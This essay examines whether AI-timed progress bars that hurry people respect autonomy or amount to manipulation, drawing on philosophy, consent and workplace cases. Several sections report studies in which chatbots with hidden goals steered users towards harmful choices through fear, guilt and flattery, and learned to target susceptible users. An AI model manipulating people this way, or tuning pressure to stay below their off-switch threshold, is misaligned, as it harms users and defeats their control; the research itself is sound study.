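Some theories of autonomy focus on people's attitudes to their own motives. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack certain desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt argued that when the craving leads the addict to take the drug, the addict acts against their own will.

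The progress bar gives people a first-order desire to answer before it fills up. A student who tends to daydream may welcome that desire, while one who would rather check every subtraction may resent it, even if their response times are identical. There is good reason to ask people about the progress bar, because many will have no opinion of it until they are asked.

People can come to approve of a motive for bad reasons. An employer could praise the fastest workers until everyone else wanted to be hurried too. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) examines Gerald Dworkin's theory, which includes two conditions meant to rule out such cases. The person must identify with their motives after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to them. Vice argues that someone can meet both conditions and still not be autonomous.

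Theories of this type also face a regress, because if a desire needs the approval of a second-order desire, it's unclear why the second-order desire doesn't need the approval of a third-order one. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the theories by how they respond to this problem. In structural theories, such as Frankfurt's, autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together now, while in procedural theories, such as Dworkin's, it depends on how the person came to have them. The paper finds difficulties with both. How a person came to have their desires seems especially important for timed pressure, because an agent that influences someone for months could help produce the attitude that is later taken for approval.

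### Being hurried by someone else

Joseph Raz's theory, in *The Morality of Freedom*, gives more weight to a person's circumstances. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) explains that, for Raz, an autonomous person is "part author of his own life". This requires an adequate range of options, suitable mental abilities such as the ability to plan, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

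Raz uses two people to show that someone can make choices all day and still not be autonomous, because their options are inadequate. The Man in the Pit can make only trivial choices, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except how to stay alive. A settings page that let people pick the bar's colour, position and sound, but not remove it, would give them trivial choices like the man's.

Independence depends on how a person's situation came about. Burra describes Raz's view that two people can face identical choices, yet only one has had their autonomy invaded, because somebody deliberately interfered with their life. A gardener hurrying because the light is fading may feel the same pressure as workers whose supervisor dimmed the lamps to make them hurry, but only the workers are subjected to another person's will. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this concern with relations between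 people is fundamental to Raz's account, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

The two families of theories can disagree. For example, someone may love racing the bar at the only job they could get. Under a theory based on endorsement, they would probably be autonomous in this respect, while for Raz it would depend on what else they could have done. A defence of timed pressure is stronger if it satisfies both kinds of theory.

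### When timed pressure respects autonomy

Here is an argument that tries to do so:

1. The person shares the goal that the agent serves.
2. The pressure advances that goal.
3. The person understands the arrangement.
4. The person can end it.
5. Pressure that meets these conditions is one of the means by which the person governs their own actions, so it respects their autonomy.

The conclusion follows only if all four conditions hold. If one fails, the pressure may still be justified in some other way. For example, it is right to hurry people with a fire alarm they never agreed to, because their lives are at risk.

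People meet the condition about goals if they have their own reasons for wanting what the agent pursues and know what it ignores. Requiring them to want speed for its own sake would be too strict. A translator may not care about a client's manual and still have good reasons to finish it quickly. Someone who wants to be both quick and correct partly shares the goal of an agent that scores only speed.

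People can autonomously choose a useless timer, but whether it works matters when somebody else has told them it does. A person who accepts the bar because they were told it would make them faster has not agreed to be slowed down, and by the earlier estimate about nine of the 40 students in the agent's group were slower with it. The group's average is a good reason to try the bar, but a person can tell whether to keep it only from their own results.

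Someone might lock the progress bar on for 25 minutes because they know they'll want to turn it off. Homer's Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. This kind of choice looks like an exercise of autonomy, so the fourth condition should allow short commitments that people make for themselves, but not commitments that an employer or teacher makes for them.

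Time pressure can also make it harder for people to decide to stop it. Someone rushing to answer has little attention left to consider whether they want the pressure, and pressing the off button takes time. People therefore need both an off button and a calm moment to reconsider.

Even together, the four conditions aren't quite enough. Someone who has learned from months under the bar to value speed above everything else may sincerely report that they share the agent's goal. Dworkin's condition about history has to apply too, so the goal should be one the person would keep after thinking about how they acquired it.

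### A timer, a trial, a lesson and a job

| | Shares the goal | Pressure advances it | Understands the arrangement | Can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sets their own timer | Yes | They can find out | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer in the trial | Partly | On average, with learned timing | Partly | By leaving the study |
| Pupil in a compulsory lesson | Perhaps | Unknown for learning | If the teacher explains it | No |
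| Employee whose pay depends on speed | For the money | If the pay rate holds | If the employer explains it | At a price |

A person who sets their own timer is the easy case. They choose the goal, know the rule because they wrote it, and can stop whenever they like. If the timer makes them miserable, it harms their welfare, but nobody has overridden their will. The case is harder when a learned policy replaces the timer, because the person no longer knows the rule.

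Xu and Zhang report that every volunteer read and signed a consent form, and that an experimenter answered questions to make sure they understood it. The local ethics board had approved the study. Xu and Zhang do not report whether participants knew that an algorithm timed the bar for half of them and a coin toss for the rest. They also don't mention a control that let participants remove the bar. Volunteers can normally leave a study like this, but leaving might have meant giving up a chance at $70.

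The volunteers' signed consent clearly covers doing sums for research while a progress bar appears and disappears, but it's much less clear that it covers a program using their response times to decide when to hurry them. If the volunteers didn't know about this, the omission was small, since the sessions were short and the bar was harmless to most people. The omission may also have had a scientific reason, because people who knew might have tried to outguess the program. In that case, the interviews afterwards would have been a good time to tell them.

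A compulsory lesson fails the fourth condition, however well the teacher explains the bar, but that doesn't make the lesson wrong. According to Burra, Raz accepts some coercion that promotes autonomy. School can build the mental abilities that autonomy requires, but this defence depends on what the pupil learns, which the trial did not test. The teacher could remove much of the problem by making the bar optional within the lesson.

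The employee's case depends on how the bar affects pay. Suppose a clerk earns 2 cents per sum and takes five seconds on each, which comes to $14.40 an hour. If the bar cuts the time per sum by 5.3 percent, pay rises to about $15.21. Turning the bar off would then lose the clerk about 80 cents an hour, and the clerk can decide whether the extra money is worth the strain.

Now suppose the employer notices that everyone has sped up and cuts the rate until the faster pace earns $14.40 again. A clerk who turns the bar off would then earn $13.64. The clerk can still turn it off, and doing so lowers their pay by about as much as before. But the only benefit of leaving it on is now to avoid a pay cut that the bar made possible.

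This clerk's signature would carry less weight than a volunteer's. Enoch points out in the *Philosophical Review* that people usually have a heavily restricted set of options when they consent, and that the force of "I hereby consent" depends strongly on such background conditions. Someone who needs this job to pay the rent is closer to the Hounded Woman than one would think from the contract.

It is more useful, though, to ask whether the clerk can refuse the progress bar and keep the job on the same terms than whether the clerk has an adequate range of options in life. Requiring that every employee have such a range before anyone may show them a progress bar would be a mistake. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that adequacy requires considerably more than people commonly assume, and that there is no plausible case for providing it to everyone. A great deal of ordinary work would fail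 that standard.

### Agreeing to a rule nobody can state

Even a perfect consent form could not have let volunteers read the agent's rule, because the rule consists of the weights of a neural network. Xu and Zhang could only guess why their agent applied less time pressure after the first 20 questions. It's therefore unclear how the third condition could be met, since people would have to understand an arrangement that its designers can't fully describe.

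Yeung (2017) raises a similar worry about commercial software in *'Hypernudge'*. A nudge changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. A speed hump is a static nudge because it is the same for every driver, while Google Maps is a dynamic one because it suggests a new route whenever the driver ignores the last. Yeung calls such dynamic systems hypernudges when they use large amounts of data to keep adjusting what each person sees, based on that person's behaviour and on trends across the population. They also send data back to the designer for other uses.

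Yeung argues that notice and consent don't make this legitimate. Most people neither read nor understand privacy policies, and by one estimate reading them all would take 244 hours a year. A short notice leaves out what people need to know, while a complete one overwhelms them. Companies also collect data for purposes that neither they nor their users have thought of yet. When Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study their emotions, it claimed they had agreed by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that the users could not reasonably have expected the experiment, and that Facebook probably hadn't foreseen it when it wrote the terms.

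Agreeing to share data also isn't agreeing to be deceived, which Yeung thinks needs specific consent. Her example is a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that it displays healthier food more prominently so that customers will choose it. The sign may make the nudge acceptable, particularly if people can eat elsewhere, but it will probably change how well the nudge works.

Much of this applies only weakly to Xu and Zhang's agent, which adjusts to each person's response times but has only two actions and a frozen policy. Freezing the policy matters for consent because people then agree to something definite that researchers have already tested, even if nobody can describe it in words. If the policy keeps learning, people agree to whatever it later becomes, which is much closer to Yeung's worry about future purposes.

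An everyday example also counts against requiring a rule that someone can state. A runner may hire a coach who shouts at the right moments but cannot explain how they choose them. The runner consents to the coach's judgement, and it would be odd to say that the coaching violates the runner's autonomy.

The comparison with a coach helps, but the runner can rely on more than a promise that the shouting works. A good coach cares about the runner's health as well as speed, notices a limp, and will explain why today was so hard if the runner asks. The regulation agent receives eleven numbers and optimizes only for speed. But a coach can do far more damage than a progress bar, so people need less trust to accept the bar.

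A written rule therefore seems unnecessary for consent. People in the coin-toss group couldn't have predicted their schedule either, but a single sentence would have told them everything important about it. To consent to a learned policy, they would need to know its goal, what data it uses, what it can do to them, and how it has affected others. That is enough for a frozen policy with two actions, but it would be much less reassuring for an agent that could write its own messages, because a list of possible actions would no longer tell people much.

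### When people turn the help off

An off switch lets people act on what they learn after consenting. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, studied how people use one. Participants made decisions of varying difficulty while an AI assistant gave unrequested advice on every decision, on a random subset, or on a "complementary" subset, apparently the decisions where its help was most useful. They could turn the advice off and on again at any time.

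Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead people to turn the assistant off. They were then slow to turn it back on, even when the advice would clearly have helped. The conference abstract gives no figures for how slow they were or how much they lost.

The first finding supports giving people a switch, since they used it to get rid of something that seemed useless to them. The second shows that respecting autonomy can leave people somewhat worse off. With the progress bar, they would lose only seconds, whereas someone who went without good advice could get important decisions wrong.

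Mayer also models when people turn the advice off and on, and uses the model to plan advice that avoids driving them away. For an adviser, this will often mean staying quiet when it has nothing useful to add, which benefits everyone. The same method is more worrying when an agent uses time pressure, because it could learn to keep the pressure just below the level at which people would turn it off. Its designer could then cite the fact that they never turned it off as proof that they were content.

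### What a designer would have to provide

People should be able to choose the agent's goal, and to refuse the agent if none of the choices suits them. Xu and Zhang's simulated user never makes mistakes because of pressure, so a developer who trained an agent on it could honestly offer people only "faster" or "no bar", and not "faster but still accurate".

**Disclosure.** A notice for the existing agent could be short:

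> A progress bar will sometimes appear above the question. Nothing happens when it fills up. A program decides when to show it based only on your response times. We trained the program to make people answer faster, and we can't fully explain its choices. In one trial, people were about 5 percent faster on average, but some were slower. You can turn the bar off at any time.

This might weaken the effect, as Yeung expects the cafeteria sign to do. Telling Xu and Zhang's participants that the bar carried no penalty did not remove the urgency, but nobody has tested the rest of the notice. Researchers could show the notice to half the participants in a new trial and compare the two groups' response times.

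The stop button should remove the bar immediately and keep it off until the person turns it back on. Using the button shouldn't lower anyone's pay rate or marks, and people should have regular breaks to think about whether they want the bar back. Designers should count how often people press the button, but keep those counts out of the agent's training so that the agent can't learn to stop people from pressing it.

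The program could leave the bar out of some sessions, chosen at random, and show the person their averages with and without it. By the earlier estimates of how many answers are needed, detecting a 5 percent gain in speed would take about 48 minutes of arithmetic, and detecting a rise in errors from 4 to 6 percent would take more than two and a half hours. That's too long for a single experiment, but a regular user would do that much arithmetic within a week or two. The results should go only to that user, because an employer who had them would know which workers to put under pressure.

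## Manipulation and whether timed pressure counts as it

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor force, and the word is usually meant as a criticism. An employer can override people's wishes without manipulating them. For example, a supervisor who tells a clerk to work faster or lose the job is making a threat, and the clerk knows it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and whether the progress bar qualifies depends largely on which of them is right.

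*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can think about and evaluate, and from coercion, which constrains their options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. The bar does neither. People lose nothing when it fills up, so it doesn't coerce them. It does show how many seconds have passed, but someone whose instructions put accuracy first has little reason to care whether an answer takes four seconds or six.

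The bar could still be a nudge, but that wouldn't settle whether it's manipulative, because Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people make an informed choice, but placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it works outside people's awareness.

### Four ways to hurry someone

The ordinary progress bar is visible and carries no penalty. Xu and Zhang's interviewees said that racing it made them faster but also more stressed.

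An employer could secretly run the office clock fast to get more work out of people. Sakurai, Ban and colleagues in Japan have tried something close to this. Their 2016 paper, *時計の外観および動作が作業速度に与える影響の検証* (roughly, "how a clock's appearance and movement affect working speed"), reports that they had already changed how fast people worked by controlling the speed of a clock's hands.

A false heartbeat misleads people about their own bodies if they believe the beat is theirs. Xu and Zhang describe BoostMeUp, a system that aims to regulate emotion and improve performance by vibrating like a heartbeat, but at a different rate from the wearer's own. They also cite evidence that false heart-rate feedback can give people an illusion of effort.

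Finally, a regulation agent could receive a signal of a person's distress as well as their response times, and learn to show the bar when they are too tired or upset to ignore it.

### What makes an influence manipulative

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) sorts most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or putting pressure on them.

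Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The bar doesn't do that, since people see it and can decide to ignore it. But nagging and guilt trips don't do it either, and both are standard examples of manipulation. If bypassing reason instead means any influence other than giving reasons, the bar counts, but so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. People raced a bar they knew was harmless, so its influence was probably at least partly non-rational. That isn't enough to make it manipulation, because racing a friend to the corner for no prize is also partly non-rational and doesn't involve manipulation.

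Noggle's own account from 1996 is more specific. It holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters, and that manipulators try to make people fall short of these standards. A false heartbeat does this by giving wearers a false belief about their bodies. The bar is harder to judge. Some urgency was appropriate in the trial, because speed broke ties for pay, but a person who feels they must answer before the bar fills is more hurried than the situation calls for. Philosophers who favour this kind of account disagree about whose standards count. If the influencer's do, a designer who sincerely believes the urgency is appropriate isn't manipulating anyone, even if it isn't appropriate.

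The fast clock may be another case of a false belief, but Sakurai and colleagues had not yet tested which feature of the clock changed people's speed. If people just matched the tempo of the hands, a false belief about the time would play no part. In *非線形的に変動する残り時間の提示による作業効率向上手法*, Tsutsumi, Takashima and Nishimoto showed people a false amount of remaining time. Their results suggest that this can improve efficiency among people who pay close attention to the time left, which fits the idea that beliefs about time matter.

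In this debate, "pressure" means making it unpleasant for someone not to comply, for example by sulking or nagging, but not so unpleasant that it amounts to coercion. The bar does this only through the discomfort of watching it fill up, so it resembles mild nagging. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest analyses of manipulation, counted pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will stop the person from resisting. By this standard, the ordinary bar probably isn't manipulative, but the bar timed for moments of distress is.

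In 2025, Noggle argued that trickery and pressure both work by leading people into mistakes. With pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. On this account, the bar manipulates a student who answers early to beat it despite thinking they ought to check the subtraction, but not one who stops daydreaming and concentrates when it appears. Both could truthfully tell an interviewer that they raced the bar, so the interviews don't show how many people it manipulated in this sense.

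Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Anyone can see that the ordinary bar is there to hurry them, but not that it appeared because of their last ten response times. This concealment matters much more when the bar is timed for distress, because people would have good reason to object if they knew why it had appeared.

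Susser and colleagues worry about timing of this kind. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at the teenagers.

They also argue that people who know about an influence can normally take it into account. The interviews about the bar are evidence against this, at least for urgency.

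In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. One of his examples, from Moti Gorin, involves two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. The other offers her drinks and is open about wanting her to relapse, and during a stressful time she gives in. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim notices, although the manipulator has done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues can reply that a manipulator whose victim notices has tried to manipulate and failed. But this reply doesn't address the example of the two colleagues, because the one offering drinks never tried to hide anything.

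On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. He first called this disregard carelessness and later indifference. The regulation agent fits the definition almost exactly. It learned when to show the bar only from how quickly people answered, regardless of whether the bar gave them a reason to hurry. A bar that appeared only when a real deadline was close would be different, because it would be there to tell people about a reason to hurry.

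Many other systems that learn to change behaviour by trial and error also fit the definition. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, acknowledges the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative. He also thinks manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents get small children to do something without explaining why. So we can easily call the bar manipulative on his account, but we learn little about how bad it is by doing so.

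| Account | Ordinary bar | Secretly fast clock | False heartbeat that the wearer believes | Bar timed for distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses conscious reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trickery | If the urgency is excessive | If it works through a false belief | Yes | If the urgency is excessive |
| Pressure aimed at a weakness | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Only the timing rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people don't know the timing rule |
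| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about the ordinary bar, which is also the only one of the four that Xu and Zhang tested. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher who works on manipulation, suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature people are complaining about. That feature is deception in the case of the clock and the heartbeat, taking advantage of someone's condition in the case of the bar timed for distress, and an urge to hurry that some people would rather not have in the case of the ordinary bar. An off button deals with the urge reasonably well but not with deception, because people who don't know that the clock runs fast have no reason to turn it off.

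### Can a program without intentions manipulate?

An employer who speeds up the clock intends to deceive people. Xu and Zhang also had a purpose, since they intended the progress bar to create a sense of urgency. But no human decided when a particular person should see it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as buying a product. It could end up using tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say such a program manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent these tactics.

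Requiring a conscious intention seems too strict even for people. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulative, manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention. But Joan presumably has an unconscious motive, such as resentment, and the regulation agent has nothing like that.

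Klenk's 2024 version avoids the problem by focusing on an influence's function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whether or not any designer intended it. Similarly, the agent's timing has the function of speeding people up, because training reinforced the choices that did so. This seems the better approach, since people the agent hurries at a bad moment have the same complaint whether or not anyone planned it. It also still holds designers responsible, since they chose what training would reinforce.

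### Four criteria for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. It describes four criteria that a definition of manipulation could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It points out difficulties with each and doesn't offer them as a test with a set threshold.

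A system has an incentive to change something about a person if the change would increase its reward in training. More formally, there has to be a path from the system's action, through the change, to the reward. With a real person, the regulation agent's path would be

show the bar → feeling of urgency → shorter response time → reward

The simulated user has response times but no feelings, so in training the path is

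show the bar → shorter response time → reward

The agent therefore had an incentive to make people faster, but no separate incentive to make them feel anything. It also had no incentive to change them in lasting ways, because the simulated user doesn't remember earlier pressure. Carroll and colleagues describe how designers can hide an incentive deliberately, by training a system on a model where its actions can't affect certain parts of the person. Xu and Zhang seem to have done this by accident. Their agent could not learn to aim at making people anxious, though it can still make them anxious as a side effect.

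In the technical sense used here, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. The agent's timing is systematic, but its policy doesn't predict what will happen if it shows the bar. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss requires the system to foresee the result of its action. The agent probably fails that requirement, but it meets the others because it has an alternative, can observe the result and benefits from it.

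Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People can see the bar but not the rule for its timing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who are aware of an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. This division doesn't fit the bar, because someone who sees it, dislikes it and can ignore it without losing anything isn't being coerced, and nobody has given them an argument that could persuade them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes the more cautious view that covertness is a good sign of manipulation but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

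Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. It is usually hard to say what would have happened otherwise. For a social media feed, it's unclear whether the comparison should be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Xu and Zhang's trial has an obvious comparison, because every participant also did a session without the bar. By that comparison, the bar did little detectable harm on average, though some people were slower or more anxious with it.

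The regulation agent has a clear incentive to influence people and hides part of how it influences them, but it barely plans and does little harm. It would have an incentive to exploit distress if it received the distress signal and were trained on a simulated user who answers faster when upset.

### How training could lead to manipulation

The general worry about agents like this one can be set out as an argument:

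1. The agent gets more reward when a person's behaviour changes in a certain direction.
2. Some of the ways it could produce that change bypass the person's reasons.
3. Nothing in its reward or its other rules excludes those ways.
4. Training tends to find whatever earns the most reward.
5. The agent is therefore likely to bypass people's reasons whenever doing so works best.

The first premise is true of the regulation agent by design, since its reward rises as response times fall.

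The second is only weakly true of the agent. Over 100 questions, it could produce about 10³⁰ different schedules, but all of them use the same harmless bar. It can't lie, flatter, threaten or invent a new kind of cue, which is a good reason to worry less about it. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that systems with little power to influence people will probably have little incentive to try. Timing alone can still do some damage. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, for example, caused more errors just by changing when the stop signals appeared.

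The third premise holds too. The agent earns the same reward whether a person saves a second by concentrating or by panicking. Changing this would be difficult because no sensor measures whether the agent influenced a person through their reasons. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This would help unless the system itself had produced the approval.

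The fourth premise is the least certain. Training finds a manipulative tactic only if it works on whoever the agent practises on and works better than the alternatives. Giving people good reasons may work better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites large experiments on political persuasion in which AI systems changed people's minds mainly by supplying facts. Klenk, who counts a politician as manipulative for making sound arguments purely to win votes, would still say the same of an agent that gave reasons only because they worked. But most people would much rather deal with that agent than with one that relied on fear.

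### When the agent can write

Unlike the regulation agent, a language model that talks to people can invent a deadline, play down a risk or make someone feel guilty. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues tested what happens when such a system has a hidden goal.

In one study, 233 people considered hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that went over budget and one with a subscription that cost more in the long run. People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

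All the chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. A neutral one tried to help the user. A manipulative one had a scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Share of decisions that shifted towards a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
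|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8 percent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent with the hidden goal. The gap is large either way.)

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shifts, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to produce them. This goes a little too far, because they instructed the plain manipulative chatbot to influence people covertly and to consider their emotions and the weaknesses that came with their personality traits, which is much more guidance than a number to maximize.

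The chatbot with the list used false urgency in only 3.0 percent of its messages about purchases and 0.3 percent of those about emotional problems. It relied far more on making people feel good. A system that can choose its words may therefore have little need for time pressure, although nobody in this trial faced a real deadline or had real money at stake.

Most people also found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the purchase decisions, 13.2 percent of people who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9 percent of those whose chatbot also had tactics. The tactics made the ulterior motive easier to notice but did not make the chatbot more effective.

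Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro, a more recent model than GPT-4o, on a much larger scale. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with about half of these participants. With the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or make up information.

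In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. The eight include false urgency or scarcity, but the most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. These results are better evidence that a goal alone can lead to manipulation than Sabour and colleagues' trial is.

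More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. For policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. For supplements, the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. They might backfire, but the model may also have used them more on people who were already resisting.

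These results weaken the argument's fourth premise, because an agent trained to change people's minds might learn to drop tactics that don't work. They don't refute it, because some tactics, such as making people doubt the information around them, were associated with more change in belief, and training could reinforce those. Neither research team trained a model on its success with the people it talked to. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to single out the most susceptible ones.

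One possible defence is to tell people about manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that does this, and measures whether it helps by tracking changes in people's beliefs. Disclosure should work best against influence that depends on being hidden, such as that of a chatbot with a secret sales target, and will probably do less against time pressure.

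The regulation agent is fairly safe now because it has only one mild cue and its simulated user has no anxiety to exploit. Designers have good reasons to change both, but an agent that can write its own messages and has a realistic model of anxiety could learn which kinds of pressure work best on someone who is upset. Designers could keep much of the present protection by letting the agent choose only from messages that a person has written and checked, so that it could learn when to send an honest message without being able to invent a dishonest one.

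## Use at work, in delivery and in shops, and the legal limits

Companies already use software to hurry people. Most of it is cruder than Xu and Zhang's agent, but it can still be effective. In the contest with two squares, a schedule fixed in advance steered people about three quarters as much as one that responded to each person.

### Deadlines, work rates and countdowns

Meituan and Ele.me, for years China's two largest food-delivery apps, give riders a time limit for every order. Lai Youxuan's investigation for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), describes riders who ran red lights and rode against the traffic because a late delivery would cost them money. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2019 that they used deep learning to predict delivery times from records of earlier orders. The program learns to match past times and gets no reward for making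 the next rider faster, so it is not reinforcement learning.

Lai cites police figures from Shanghai, where a delivery rider died or suffered an injury every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. The figures don't show how much of the danger came from the time limits, because they don't compare these riders with others who had more time.

Amazon usually measures how many items its warehouse workers handle per hour and how long they go without scanning anything. In a 2018 letter that *The Verge* published the following year, Amazon's lawyers wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. In a 2023 decision against Amazon's French warehouse company, France's data-protection authority described finer measures, including one that flagged any item a worker scanned less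 than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. That measure is close to the regulation agent's input, but Amazon used it to catch people who were going too fast and might make mistakes.

The evidence of harm is better for warehouses than for delivery. A US Senate committee's majority staff reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that an internal Amazon study had linked speed to injuries. Amazon disputes the report and considers the internal study flawed. The dispute over the internal study matters more because the comparison with the industry average doesn't separate the effect of pace from other possible differences in the work.

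Ride-hailing apps mostly press drivers to keep working, not to work faster. Noam Scheiber reported in the *New York Times* in 2017 that when Uber drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them they were only a few dollars short of a round or arbitrary sum. This rule is simple but well timed. Ratings also put pressure on drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. This is good evidence that drivers feel the pressure, but it doesn't measure how many accidents or extra hours result.

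In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found countdown timers on 361. On 140 of those, at least one timer was deceptive, for example because the offer continued after the time ran out. The harm is mostly financial and hard to attribute to the timers. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports the European Commission's estimate that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, but that figure covers many practices besides countdowns.

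| | Who sets the goal | What the system measures | How it sets or times the pressure | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery limits | Platform | Delivery times | Learned prediction, plus company rules | Many accidents, cause not isolated |
| Warehouse rates | Employer | Items per hour, gaps between scans | Targets and thresholds | Higher injury rates, disputed cause |
| Prompts to drivers | Platform | Earnings, attempts to log off | Fixed trigger | Drivers' own accounts |
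| Shopping countdowns | Shop | Often nothing about the customer | Usually a fixed timer | Deception is clear, cost of timers is not |

None of these accounts describes a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses when to apply pressure. But two of the systems learn from people or compare them with one another, which can increase the pressure without anyone deciding to.

### How a delivery limit can shrink

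Suppose riders have 40 minutes for a trip. To be safe, they aim to arrive with a tenth of the time to spare, so they take 36 minutes. The system estimates from these trips that the journey takes 36 minutes, adds two minutes of slack, and sets the next limit at 38. Riders again aim to finish with a tenth to spare, so they take about 34 minutes.

| Round | Limit (minutes) | Time riders take (minutes) |
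|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 36.2 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 29.8 |

A rider who needs 34 minutes while obeying the traffic laws would be on time for four rounds and late in the fifth. The limit would keep falling towards 20 minutes, where a tenth of the limit equals the two minutes of slack, unless riders physically couldn't go any faster.

The system's predictions in this example are always close to the actual trip times, but it wrongly treats the time people take when hurrying as the time the trip needs. The error grows when careful riders lose money and quit, because the remaining data then come from faster riders.

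Learning from past trips doesn't always cause this. If the designer sets the slack as a percentage of the average trip, the limit falls only when the slack is below about 11 percent. With 10 percent slack, the limit shrinks by 1 percent each round, and with 15 percent it grows by 3.5 percent.

The regulation agent can't enter such a loop while it is frozen, but an employer could easily create one around it by basing next month's target on this month's times. Comparing workers with each other has a similar effect. If a warehouse always warns its slowest 5 percent, it will warn just as many people after everyone has sped up.

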